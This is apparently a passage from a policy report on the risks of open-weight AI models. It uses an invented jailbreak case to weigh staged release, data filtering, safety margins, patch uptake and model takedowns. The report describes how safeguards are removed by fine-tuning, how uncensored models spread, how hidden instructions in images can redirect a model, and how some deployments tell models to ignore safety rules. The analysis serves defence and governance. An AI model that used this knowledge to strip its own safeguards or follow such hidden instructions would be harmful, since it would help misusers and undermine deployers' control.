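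Z.ai had reason to be cautious. By its own figures, reported in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model scored 84.5 on a test of finding flaws, up from 77.2 for the previous model, and 54.4 on a test of exploiting them, up from 24.4. Z.ai wrote in the model card that this ability had "developed faster than we expected". Both models have the same base, so the whole gain came from later training, which included practice at cyber tasks. A developer therefore has to test a model again after each further round of training, because its choice of original training data cannot settle the model's safety.

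The two-week delay gave defenders a head start on repairing their software. A similar delay would give deployers time to set up filters against a jailbreak. It is harder to judge how much the delay improved the safety of the model itself. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia later used the release as an example in the framework it wrote with Z.ai, so neither organisation is a neutral judge of it.

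A developer can also restrict access to a model without withholding it entirely. Özcan and colleagues suggest allowing only credentialed researchers to download the riskiest models, as some medical databases do with patient data, or letting researchers experiment in a controlled environment without giving them the weights. The first option works only if every approved researcher keeps the weights secure. Casper and colleagues discuss a third option, in which users run part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. This slows the model down because the two parts must keep exchanging data. Attackers can also reconstruct the hidden part if it is small.

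### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Another precaution is to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several text models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models were meant to know little about the biology relevant to weapons but to be otherwise normal.

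The first filter searched each document for terms that a language model had extracted from biology papers, and flagged any document containing at least two of them. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document, or 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in the final stage. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored the harmless ones, which reduced removals to 4.96 per cent. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

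The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training. They also resisted prompt attacks better than the unfiltered model did. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, they measured knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones, so the results do not directly show how much less the models would help someone building a weapon.

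Filtering did not stop the models from making good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such material prevented this, but no defence withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

Later evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues concluded in a 2026 review that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. They also report that OpenAI researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Developers seldom disclose how much they filtered or how, so it is difficult to say why one attempt worked and another did not. Filtering may also be poorly suited to some dangers, such as hacking. Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity need much of the same knowledge, so a developer could not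 easily keep a model like GLM-5.3 from learning about hacking without making it less useful for defence. Extending filtering to images is also an unsolved problem. This matters for vision-language models, which could learn from a diagram what the filter had removed from the text.

### A wider safety margin than for a hosted model

Tse and colleagues recommend judging open-weight models more strictly than hosted ones. They say the developer should measure what a well-resourced team could get the model to do by retraining it, rather than what it does with its safeguards intact. The developer should also set a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities, because after release it can't choose who uses the model or monitor what they do.

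Suppose testers score a model's ability to help with a dangerous task from 0 to 100. The model scores 20 with its refusals working and 55 after determined retraining. If the limit for a hosted service is 50, the developer can offer the model on its own servers, because it controls the safeguards there and the score of 20 applies. Releasing the weights would let others retrain the model, so the score of 55 would apply, which is 15 points over the limit if the limit for open weights is 40.

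The right limit also depends on how well society can protect itself. For example, a model's information about viruses is less dangerous if companies that make DNA screen every order. A developer should also compare its model with what people can already get elsewhere, since a model that only matches existing tools adds little risk. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate over many releases, even if each looks acceptable alone.

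### Protection against a jailbreak that nobody foresaw

In the invented case, outsiders found the flaw seven months after release. A period of restricted access would have helped only if testers had found it sooner. Suppose they take 30 weeks on average to find such a flaw, with the same chance of finding it each week. The chance that they find it within *t* weeks is then 1 − e^(−*t*/30), or about 6 per cent for a two-week period and 35 per cent for a 13-week one. The company could improve these odds by asking testers to concentrate on images. If testers found the flaw, the company could repair the model while it still controlled every copy.

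Filtering the training data depends less on luck, because the developer has to foresee which knowledge is dangerous but not how an attacker will try to extract it. No jailbreak, whether it uses text, a picture or sound, can extract information the model never learned. An attacker could still supply the missing information, for instance by photographing a textbook page, though someone who has the page needs the model less. Filtering does little to prevent harms that require no special knowledge. A filtered model would probably be just as helpful to a customer who used the insurer's photo tool to write a fraudulent letter.

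A wider margin limits the worst harm the jailbreak can cause but does not prevent the jailbreak. If the company released the model only after judging the risk acceptable even if the model refused nothing, a jailbreak that defeats its refusals exposes only risks the company had already considered. Filtering and a wide margin therefore protect against catastrophic misuse better than a staged release does, but a staged release can help catch the flaw. The insurer would still need to filter replies, since even a model that knows nothing about weapons can embarrass it or help its customers cheat.

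### The cost of holding models back

These precautions can also deprive people of useful models. *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), argues that restricting open models would raise costs and reduce competition. BSA is a trade group whose members build products on both open and closed models. It made a similar appeal to US lawmakers in December (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). BSA wants policymakers to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release", meaning they should look at how an organisation uses a model and not at whether its weights are public. This rule is reasonable for the insurer, whose conduct a regulator can inspect, but it offers much less protection against someone who misuses a copy at home.

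*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, explains that open weights lower prices because any company with servers can offer the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The institute says that Chinese models have become the default choice for developers who want open weights. It also cites independent tests in which these models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones. If American companies withheld their models, some deployers might therefore end up with weaker safeguards.

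American AI companies want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. The institute proposes that, in return for this protection, they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. This concedes a good deal to Özcan and colleagues, who also want testing before release. But the institute expects regular releases by default, while Özcan and colleagues expect developers to justify each one.

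The cost of caution depends heavily on its form. Suppose the flaw in the invented case would cause $10 million of damage once the weights were public, but the company could repair it if testers found it first. On the earlier figures, a 13-week stage would prevent $3.5 million of damage on average, so it would be worthwhile if the delay cost users less than that. A two-week stage would prevent about $0.6 million. Never publishing the weights would prevent more, but users would permanently lose the model's benefits. Özcan and colleagues accept that open access may remain appropriate for most models, so their proposal would cost users much less than a general restriction.

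One developer's restraint may also achieve little if a competitor publishes a similar model. Without a shared standard, the least cautious capable developer decides what the public can download. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which warned in 2025 that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous.

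### The models already distributed

The company could filter the training data for its next model, give testers three months with the image input, and assume that every refusal will fail. None of these steps would change the 2 million copies people have already downloaded.

Özcan and colleagues write that existing models need not be withdrawn, because many may count as low-risk under a credible standard. This is a reasonable expectation for many older models, but it leaves no plan for the exceptions. A favourable assessment can also become outdated, because models can gain abilities after release. The UK AI Security Institute suggests stopping downloads to slow a dangerous model's spread, and releasing a safer replacement so that people abandon the original sooner. The company makes both decisions after release, and the insurer already running the flawed model needs it to make them well.

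## Whether fixing a jailbreak matters when safeguards can be removed

Repairing the flaw costs the company in the invented case money, and may cost the insurer some needless refusals. A sceptic can argue that both are wasting their effort:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
2. Someone who has removed the safeguards can get harmful output without a jailbreak.
3. A jailbreak in an open-weight model therefore gives nobody anything they could not already get.
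4. Repairing the jailbreak therefore protects nobody.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, answers the broader argument that safety controls on open models are pointless because bad actors will use altered copies. He replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, for example by training them further where the developer allows it, and that this is no reason to leave the safeguards out. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a safeguard is useless unless it is permanent, but he doesn't identify anyone whom a repair would protect.

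### How easily people can remove safeguards

The first premise is well supported. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and the non-profit security group FAR.AI, tested nine ways of tampering with 21 open-weight language models. It scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. It counted only tampering that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by 10 per cent or less, because a model that has lost its general abilities is of little use to a criminal. In its worst case, every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness.

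The 21 models came from three families, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The sample was therefore narrower than the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* suggests when it calls them 21 of the most popular open models. Preliminary tests on two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave similar results. The study covered refusals in text and left out models whose developers had filtered dangerous knowledge from the training data.

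Hardening helped little. The most resistant of the five versions lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but hardening also made it much worse on the knowledge test. Even before anyone tampered with it, it scored only about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model.

Safeguards also tend to last longer in their inventors' tests than in other people's. Casper and colleagues note that researchers often report defences that survive thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When outsiders test such defences, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. Even a defence that lasted for thousands of steps might delay an attacker by minutes and cost them tens of dollars. Removing safeguards from a very large model costs more, and Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the figure at about $1,200 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Casper and colleagues conclude that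 developers can only hope to make removal burdensome.

Most people who misuse these models do not have to remove the safeguards themselves, because others publish models with the safeguards already removed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) identifies 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, as well as thousands of compressed copies. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as uncensored in July.

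The second premise is also broadly right. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 altered models, which complied with 80.0 per cent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models. An altered model will still refuse some requests, but its user has little need for a jailbreak.

The argument fails at the third step because it draws a conclusion about everyone who might use the jailbreak from premises about people who control a copy of the model. The insurer's customer controls the picture but not the weights, so the jailbreak gives them something they could not otherwise get from that service.

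### What a jailbreak adds to the harm

The concept of marginal risk helps make this point precise. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create beyond closed models or existing technology, such as web search. To assess it, an analyst first identifies a threat and the existing risk and defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the increase, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined had left this analysis incomplete.

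They assessed two threats themselves and found that the marginal risk was low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for sexual images altered without the subject's consent. The first judgement now looks dated. It depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. According to Vonk, Anthropic's tests in 2026 found that GLM-5.3 could build a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly, succeeded in 56.

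Developers can make the same kind of comparison before release. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then comparing it with other models. The resulting model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of capability. Tse and colleagues caution that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm a model could do later. If a model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, for instance, better reasoning makes misuse more practical.

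These comparisons help a developer decide whether to publish the weights. To decide whether to fix a jailbreak, the developer should instead compare the harm people do while the jailbreak works with the harm they would do if it stopped working and everything else, including the supply of altered models, stayed the same.

Casper and colleagues report that altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Publishing such a generator may therefore add a great deal of risk, but fixing a jailbreak in the original will hardly affect offenders who already use altered copies.

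### How the answer changes with the group

People determined to misuse a model lose little when a developer fixes a jailbreak, because they have good substitutes and are willing to look for them. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 52 web applications and 229 open-source applications that used models without safeguards, for uses from uncensored chat to writing malicious code. They also identified 11,598 models without safeguards on Hugging Face, including merged and compressed versions. On underground forums, experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal services.

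Deployers gain the most from fixing a jailbreak. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) warns that jailbreaks could expose a deployer's sensitive data, corrupt its information or disrupt its chatbots. An attacker cannot harm the insurer in these ways by running an altered model at home, so a fix on the insurer's service can prevent that harm. The fix does less to protect other people, because a customer who wants help with a fraud can still download an altered model.

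Many deployers accept input from strangers without intending to. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 computers running open-model software that anyone on the internet could reach. About 22 per cent supported image input. SentinelLABS warns that a picture could carry hidden instructions that make the model act against its operator's wishes. This attack differs from a jailbreak, and fixing one may not stop the other. But in both, the operator wants the model to resist, and the attacker can succeed with only a picture.

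A deployer can also weaken its own safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that even training on harmless material made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. If the insurer trained its model on claims photographs, it might need to restore refusals it never meant to remove. Because safeguards are fragile, this kind of deployer has reason to test and repair its model more often.

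Casual users fall between these groups. They might try for harmful output if it took a minute, but not if they first had to find an altered model and learn to run it. Some evidence suggests that small differences in effort matter. When a much easier way of removing safeguards appeared in November 2025, the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to 338, according to 10a Labs. New applications using such models had been increasing since before that surge, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025, while easier ways of running the models were appearing. Growing interest in AI may explain part of both increases, and people who publish models are hardly casual users. Still, if effort held back these enthusiasts, it probably deters casual users too.

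The same evidence means that repairs may become less useful. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become far more accessible. As altered models become easier to use, casual users have less need for a jailbreak. For people who use models only through online services, jailbreaking a model may remain easier than using an altered one for longer. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one altered model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that gives access to many companies' models.

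The following table applies this reasoning to the invented case, using hypothetical figures. Each row describes 1,000 attempts to get harmful output, and the count after the repair includes attempts that succeed because the person switches to an altered model.

| Group | Successes while the jailbreak works | Successes after the repair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined misusers with their own copies | 950 | 940 | About 1% |
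| Casual users | 400 | 240 | 40% |
| Customers attacking the insurer's service | 500 | 100 | 80% |

The third row includes only successes on the insurer's service, where nobody can switch models. The figure for casual users is based on the assumption that most of them use an online service or download the model after the repair. Someone who already has the flawed version can keep using the jailbreak.

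### The data that would settle the matter

The share of use that runs on unmodified weights is unknown. If nearly everyone used modified models, repairing the original would help very few people. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models by March 2026, but download counts are a poor measure of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21 per cent of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, 16 per cent to models with further general training, and 4 per cent to compressed models. At least 41 per cent of downloads were therefore of modified models, but these categories do not separate models whose safeguards were deliberately removed from those adapted for ordinary work.

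Scans of running models come closer to measuring use. SentinelLABS found at least 201 computers whose standing instructions told the model to ignore its safety rules, or about 0.1 per cent of those it observed. The true number may be higher because many instructions were hidden. LexisNexis' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* gives a broader measure from the same research. The researchers could read the instructions for roughly a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harm. Neither figure measures how many models have altered weights, because an operator can change the instructions without changing the weights. But both give some reason to think that only a minority of operators deliberately remove safeguards, at least on publicly accessible computers.

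The share of recorded harm that comes from each group is also missing. The available studies count tools instead of victims. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify 1,643 applications built on altered models, labelling 25 per cent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Nobody checked these labels against human judgements. Lin and colleagues found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. One listing might lead to no crimes or to thousands, so these counts cannot show how much harm a repair would prevent.

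The calculation itself would be simple. If *h* is a group's share of the harm and *r* is the proportion of that group's harm that the repair prevents, the total proportion prevented is

*h*₁*r*₁ + *h*₂*r*₂ + *h*₃*r*₃.

If the reductions in the table also apply to harm, the share of harm that the repair prevents depends on who causes it. If determined misusers cause 90 per cent of the harm, and casual users and customers attacking services cause 5 per cent each, the repair prevents about 7 per cent. If determined misusers and customers attacking services cause 40 per cent each, and casual users cause 20 per cent, it prevents about 40 per cent. The sceptic and the company could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about the value of the repair, because they expect different people to cause most of the harm.

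The company could start collecting this information by asking on its harm-report form who controlled the copy and whether anyone had altered its weights. It should also record how serious each case was, because one attack with a biological weapon would matter more than thousands of embarrassing replies from an insurer's chatbot. The fix would do the least to hinder the people most likely to attempt such an attack.

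## Whether fixes and warnings reach the copies in use

A fix protects a deployer only if the deployer hears of the flaw, is able to apply the fix and then applies it. Suppose 50 per cent of deployers hear of a flaw, 60 per cent of those can apply the fix, and 40 per cent of those who can apply it do so. The protected share is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12,

or 12 per cent. Out of 1,000 deployers, 500 never hear of the flaw, 200 hear of it but can't apply the fix, 180 could apply it but don't, and 120 have protection.

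The stage that loses the most deployers is not always the best one to improve. If all 1,000 deployers heard of the flaw and nothing else changed, 240 would be protected. If instead everyone able to apply the fix did so, 300 would be. The company in the invented case therefore needs some idea of the real share of deployers lost at each stage. Good measurements for open-weight models are scarce, but useful evidence comes from Hugging Face, from the software that loads models and from medical devices.

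### How far a warning travels

The obvious place for a warning is the model card, the page where a publisher describes a model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had cards with safety fields, but only 106 had an acceptable-use policy. In the safety sections, publishers often warned that a model might produce harmful content but didn't explain what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed. The more popular models were no better documented than the rest, so the company can't assume that a widely used derivative has a careful publisher.

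A warning on the base model's card also has to reach people who use its derivatives, which have cards of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found families with many generations of derivatives. The publisher of each derivative would have to repeat the warning.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied whether publishers repeat licence restrictions on harmful uses, which are similar to warnings. They collected the records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 links between models and those they were made from. Starting from 1,916 original models with restrictions, they followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. On their fitted curve, the share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps.

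They also found that the public record was good enough to judge a descendant's status for 38 per cent of models one step from the original. The figure was sometimes above 50 per cent between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26 per cent at the sixth and 9 per cent at the seventh. A program classified the licences, but it was correct for 95 per cent of a checked sample of 200, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

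Publishers of derivatives might be more likely to pass on a warning than a licence restriction, because they have less reason to drop advice that helps their users. But unlike the licence, a warning may appear months after the derivative is published, when its publisher has stopped looking at the base model's page.

Information can travel further than this. Xu and colleagues scored how restrictive licences were on PyPI, a public collection of Python software packages, with the original packages set at 1.00. The average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. Python packages list the packages they depend on in a form that other software can read, whereas restrictions on models are passed on only if each publisher chooses to restate them.

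More information disappears when someone builds a model into a product. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, a study of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, found that the projects kept only 0.4 per cent of the licence duties specific to machine learning. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from datasets through models to applications, and found that in 91,067 of them (39 per cent) unknown licence terms upstream became a definite label downstream. The equivalent for a jailbreak would be an untested derivative described as safe on its page.

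Few deployers seem to be looking for this kind of problem. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey in which only 6.3 per cent of people who reuse models were concerned about hidden or undocumented upstream models, compared with 16 per cent of people who publish models. An engineer at the insurer may therefore read the derivative's model card without thinking to check the base model's.

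### Tracing a derivative to its base

The easiest way to trace a derivative is to read what its publisher wrote. Hugging Face has a field for the base model, but publishers don't always fill it in. The annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* were told to check the model card, the repository and any accompanying paper.

Software can do much of this reading. Xu and colleagues used a program that checked the base-model field, the text of the card and patterns in repository names, such as the endings that people add for compressed copies. Compared with an AI judge's reading of 417 sampled repositories, the program scored 94 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed links and false ones. It correctly recognised only 69 per cent of models that had no parent. A company that used it to send warnings would bother some publishers of unrelated models, but this is a minor drawback because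 it would also reach most of the right ones.

The type of derivative affects how a warning can reach its users. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) found that 50 per cent of the links between models on Hugging Face were fine-tunes, 33 per cent adapters, 10 per cent compressed versions and 4 per cent merges. Someone who uses an adapter usually loads the base model as well, so a warning attached to the base has a good chance of reaching them. Compressed versions are harder to track because people often run them on laptops and phones that may never contact the host again.

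If the publisher doesn't name a base model, an investigator can look for it by comparing models. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative remains more like its parent than like an unrelated model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) compares models with their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents, and with models outside the family. One type of test in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) mixes two true ancestors with eight unrelated candidates.

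These methods are promising, but the tests are much easier than the company's task. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* used five family trees, four with seven models and one with nine, while the company has 3,000 derivatives to sort. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* takes publishers' own statements about their base models as the correct answers, so its results apply more to publishers who forgot to name a base than to those who would try to disguise one. This matters less for sending warnings, since a publisher who hides a model's origin is unlikely to pass them on. More seriously, nobody outside the insurer can compare the weights of a model it has trained privately.

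### People who could apply a fix but do not

Hugging Face has tried sending fixes directly to publishers. Some older file formats for weights can hide malicious code, so the company built a tool that converts models to safetensors, a safer format. The tool sends the converted file to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner only has to accept. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that developers were not accepting these requests and that most models on the site still used unsafe formats. Even owners who switch may leave the old file beside the new one, where people can still download it by mistake.

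This is discouraging because the host knew whom to contact and had done most of the work. But the conversion mainly protects people who download the model, so the model's owner gains little from accepting it. The insurer has a stronger reason to install a filter, because the filter protects its own service.

Deployers can also be slow to install updates that benefit them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) examined downloads of Keras, a widely used library for building and running neural networks, after version 3.9.0 fixed critical security flaws. Versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer releases. The researchers present this as a hint of slow adoption rather than proof. The evidence concerns software rather than weights, but replacing a model is probably harder than updating a library, since the deployer has to test how the new model behaves.

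### How completely device makers finish recalls

Medical device makers have measured how many of the flawed devices in use they correct or remove, while developers of open models mostly have to guess how many copies get fixed. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 53 of the highest-risk device recalls from 2005 to 2009. The firms had finished 40 of the recalls, and in 19 of those they had corrected or removed every device. The table shows six of the recalls in which they had not corrected or removed every device.

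| Device | Units recalled | Corrected or removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 277 | 276 | 99.6% |
| Implanted defibrillator | 14,010 | 13,839 | 98.8% |
| Pacemaker | 23,987 | 22,255 | 92.8% |
| Endoscopic injector | 9,984 | 4,114 | 41.2% |
| Insulin syringe | 471,000 | 61,351 | 13.0% |
| Heating pad | 408,599 | 119 | 0.03% |

Much of the difference comes from record-keeping. Hospitals usually record who receives an implant, and the missing pacemakers and defibrillators were those that firms had sold but couldn't find an implant record for. Nobody keeps such records for syringes or heating pads. The lowest figures also look worse than they are, because customers had probably used or thrown away most of those products. A model doesn't wear out, so people can keep using an old copy for as long as they want.

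The FDA's own checks suggest that recalls work less well than the firms' counts indicate. After a 2009 recall of external defibrillators, which needed new batteries and a software update, FDA investigators contacted a sample of users. They noted a problem in 35 of 67 checks, generally that the user had not received the notice or had not followed it. So at most 48 per cent of these users had both heard of the fault and dealt with it properly. In a recall of implanted pumps, 14 of 68 doctors had not received the notice or did not remember it, yet investigators rated the recall effective in six of those cases. The company in the invented case should likewise ask deployers whether the filter is running, since proof that it sent a letter is weak evidence of protection.

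Such checks need staff. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) covers 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. At the time of the audit, 62 per cent were still ongoing, although nearly two-thirds of those had begun in the last two years of the period. Of the recalls that the FDA had formally closed, 74 per cent had missed its three-month target for closure. Officials told GAO that they often skipped in-person checks and reviews of firms' progress reports because they had too few staff. An AI regulator with a similar duty would need a budget for verification, or it would have to rely on developers' own figures.

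### A pacemaker update for patients on record

In 2017 Abbott released a security update for pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, which it had bought that year. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reports that 465,000 implanted devices in the United States were affected. An attacker with commercially available equipment could have drained a pacemaker's battery or changed how it paced the heart, though there were no known cases of harm to patients. The update required any device trying to communicate with the pacemaker to prove it was authorised.

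The flaw in Abbott's pacemakers was close to the best case for reaching users, because doctors had records of their patients and saw them regularly, and Abbott had a working fix. But the update carried a small risk of making a pacemaker malfunction. Sophos reports that Abbott and the FDA recommended that doctors discuss the update at the patient's next scheduled visit, taking into account how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, how old the device was and what the patient preferred.

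Some patients had good reason to decline the update. If it had seriously harmed a hypothetical one patient in 10,000, updating everyone would have harmed about 46 people to prevent attacks that nobody had yet seen. Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* reports that most doctors had less experience judging security risks than medical ones, and that Abbott declined to say how many patients had received the update.

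The insurer faces a milder version of this choice if a patch causes needless refusals. Low uptake may mean that deployers never heard of the patch, or that they tested it and sensibly kept their filter instead. The company should therefore ask deployers who decline the patch why. It should also publish the uptake figure to help other developers estimate how many deployers a notice can reach.

### Reaching deployers the company does not know

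On the earlier figures for the invented case, 300 of the 400 known deployers have a filter that stops 90 per cent of attacks, another 1,600 never saw the notice, and attacks have risen to 1.8 times their previous level. For the notice to reduce successful attacks overall, the protected share *a* must satisfy

1.8 × (1 − 0.9*a*) < 1,

which means that *a* must be above about 49 per cent, or 988 of the 2,000 deployers. Persuading the last 100 known deployers would bring the total only to 400. The largest gap in this case is therefore hearing of the flaw. Ability matters less here, because a filter on replies works with any derivative.

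A register of deployers would address this gap. The host could invite people to leave a security contact when they download a model, much as hospitals record who receives an implant. The contact has to be the right person. Hospitals told GAO that manufacturers often notified whichever department had received the device. People who want to misuse the model would not sign up, and some honest firms would prefer not to reveal what they run. The register would also not include the people behind the 2 million earlier downloads, so it would mostly help with future flaws.

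Hosts could start by putting warnings on download pages. ConductAtlas, which tracks online platforms' policies, reports that Hugging Face already displays an automatic warning on a model's page when its creator tags it as not suitable for all audiences. The site could also display a warning about a known flaw and copy it to the page of every model that lists the affected model as its base. Chae and colleagues would go further and require people to acknowledge safety information before downloading.

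These warnings depend on publishers naming the base model. Xu and colleagues simulated two kinds of rule for filling in missing licence information. They measured how many steps of derivation it took before at least 80 per cent of derivatives became impossible to judge, which is currently seven. When derivatives inherited their ancestors' terms, this number did not change until the rule covered at least half of the models with missing information. When the rule also required every model it covered to have a definite status, the average rose to 8.5 steps at 50 per cent coverage and 19.8 at 75 per cent. A rule for flaws should similarly require each publisher to fill in the base-model field, either by naming a base or by stating that there is none.

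A download warning doesn't reach people who already have the file or who fetch it with an automatic script. The program that loads the model could warn many of them if, each time it started, it compared the file's checksum with a public list of affected versions. This check could run on the user's own machine, so nobody would have to tell the developer what they were running. Fine-tuning changes the checksum, so to recognize fine-tuned copies the program would also have to read the base model's name from the files stored with the weights.

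Evidence from Keras suggests such a check would spread slowly, because it would protect only people who update their software. It would also have to cover old file formats. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found that these could bypass newer protections even under settings meant to be secure. The Keras team responded by extending its protections to the old format, so this problem is manageable. Computers without an internet connection would need another way to get the list.

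A software inventory, often called a bill of materials, would help a large deployer act on a warning by listing each product's components. If the insurer's inventory named each model, its exact version and its base model, security staff could find every affected service with one search. Many hospitals lacked such systems at the time of GAO's earlier review and had to look for recalled devices by hand, sometimes in several buildings. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends generating AI inventories automatically from existing records, which would save work but also reproduce any errors in the model cards.

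The company should ask for the host's warning and the loading check first, because both can reach deployers whose names it doesn't know. Suppose together they alert 1,200 of the 1,600 missing deployers within six months. If 60 per cent of those install the filter, the number of deployers using it rises from 300 to 1,020, just above the 988 the company needs. If only half do, the number reaches 900, and the notice has still led to more successful attacks than it has prevented.

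## Whether taking a model off hosting sites reduces its use

A hosting site can put a warning on a model's page or delete the model's files. Deletion stops downloads from that page, but people who already have copies can keep using them and upload them again. How much this reduces use depends on how many people would have downloaded the model later and how many of them will look for it elsewhere.

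### Three withdrawals

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a language model built on one from Mistral, and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. They said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step (Android Authority, 2024). Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) cites an employee's account that a Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before Microsoft publishes it. Microsoft therefore removed the model to correct a missed procedure, not in response to reports of harm.

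The model spread within a few hours. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded copies to the same two sites. OctoAI, a company that charges for access to models it runs on its own servers, was already offering it under another name.

The second case involved VibeVoice, a speech model that Microsoft released on 25 August 2025. Microsoft removed the text-to-speech code on 5 September, after finding that people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft, 2025). By then users had made their own copies, which the permissive licence allowed. In 2026 Microsoft's *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face also still offered one of the original models, with a download count of about 35,000, alongside a smaller one that Microsoft had added in December.

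The largest removal was at Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. In May 2025 it banned models designed to depict real people. Users had made sexual images without consent with many of these models. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited new regulations and pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of the models and that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. They gave the copies names such as "Test model" and built a separate index where people could look up the originals.

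About a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on one other site within a few months. The true share may be higher, since copies may exist elsewhere. People probably saved the popular models first, so that tenth could account for much of the use. Civitai also gave uploaders a short notice period before deletion, which helped the archivists. Hosts can make removals more effective by keeping this period short, although honest users then have less time to find a replacement.

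### A model that its developer could switch off

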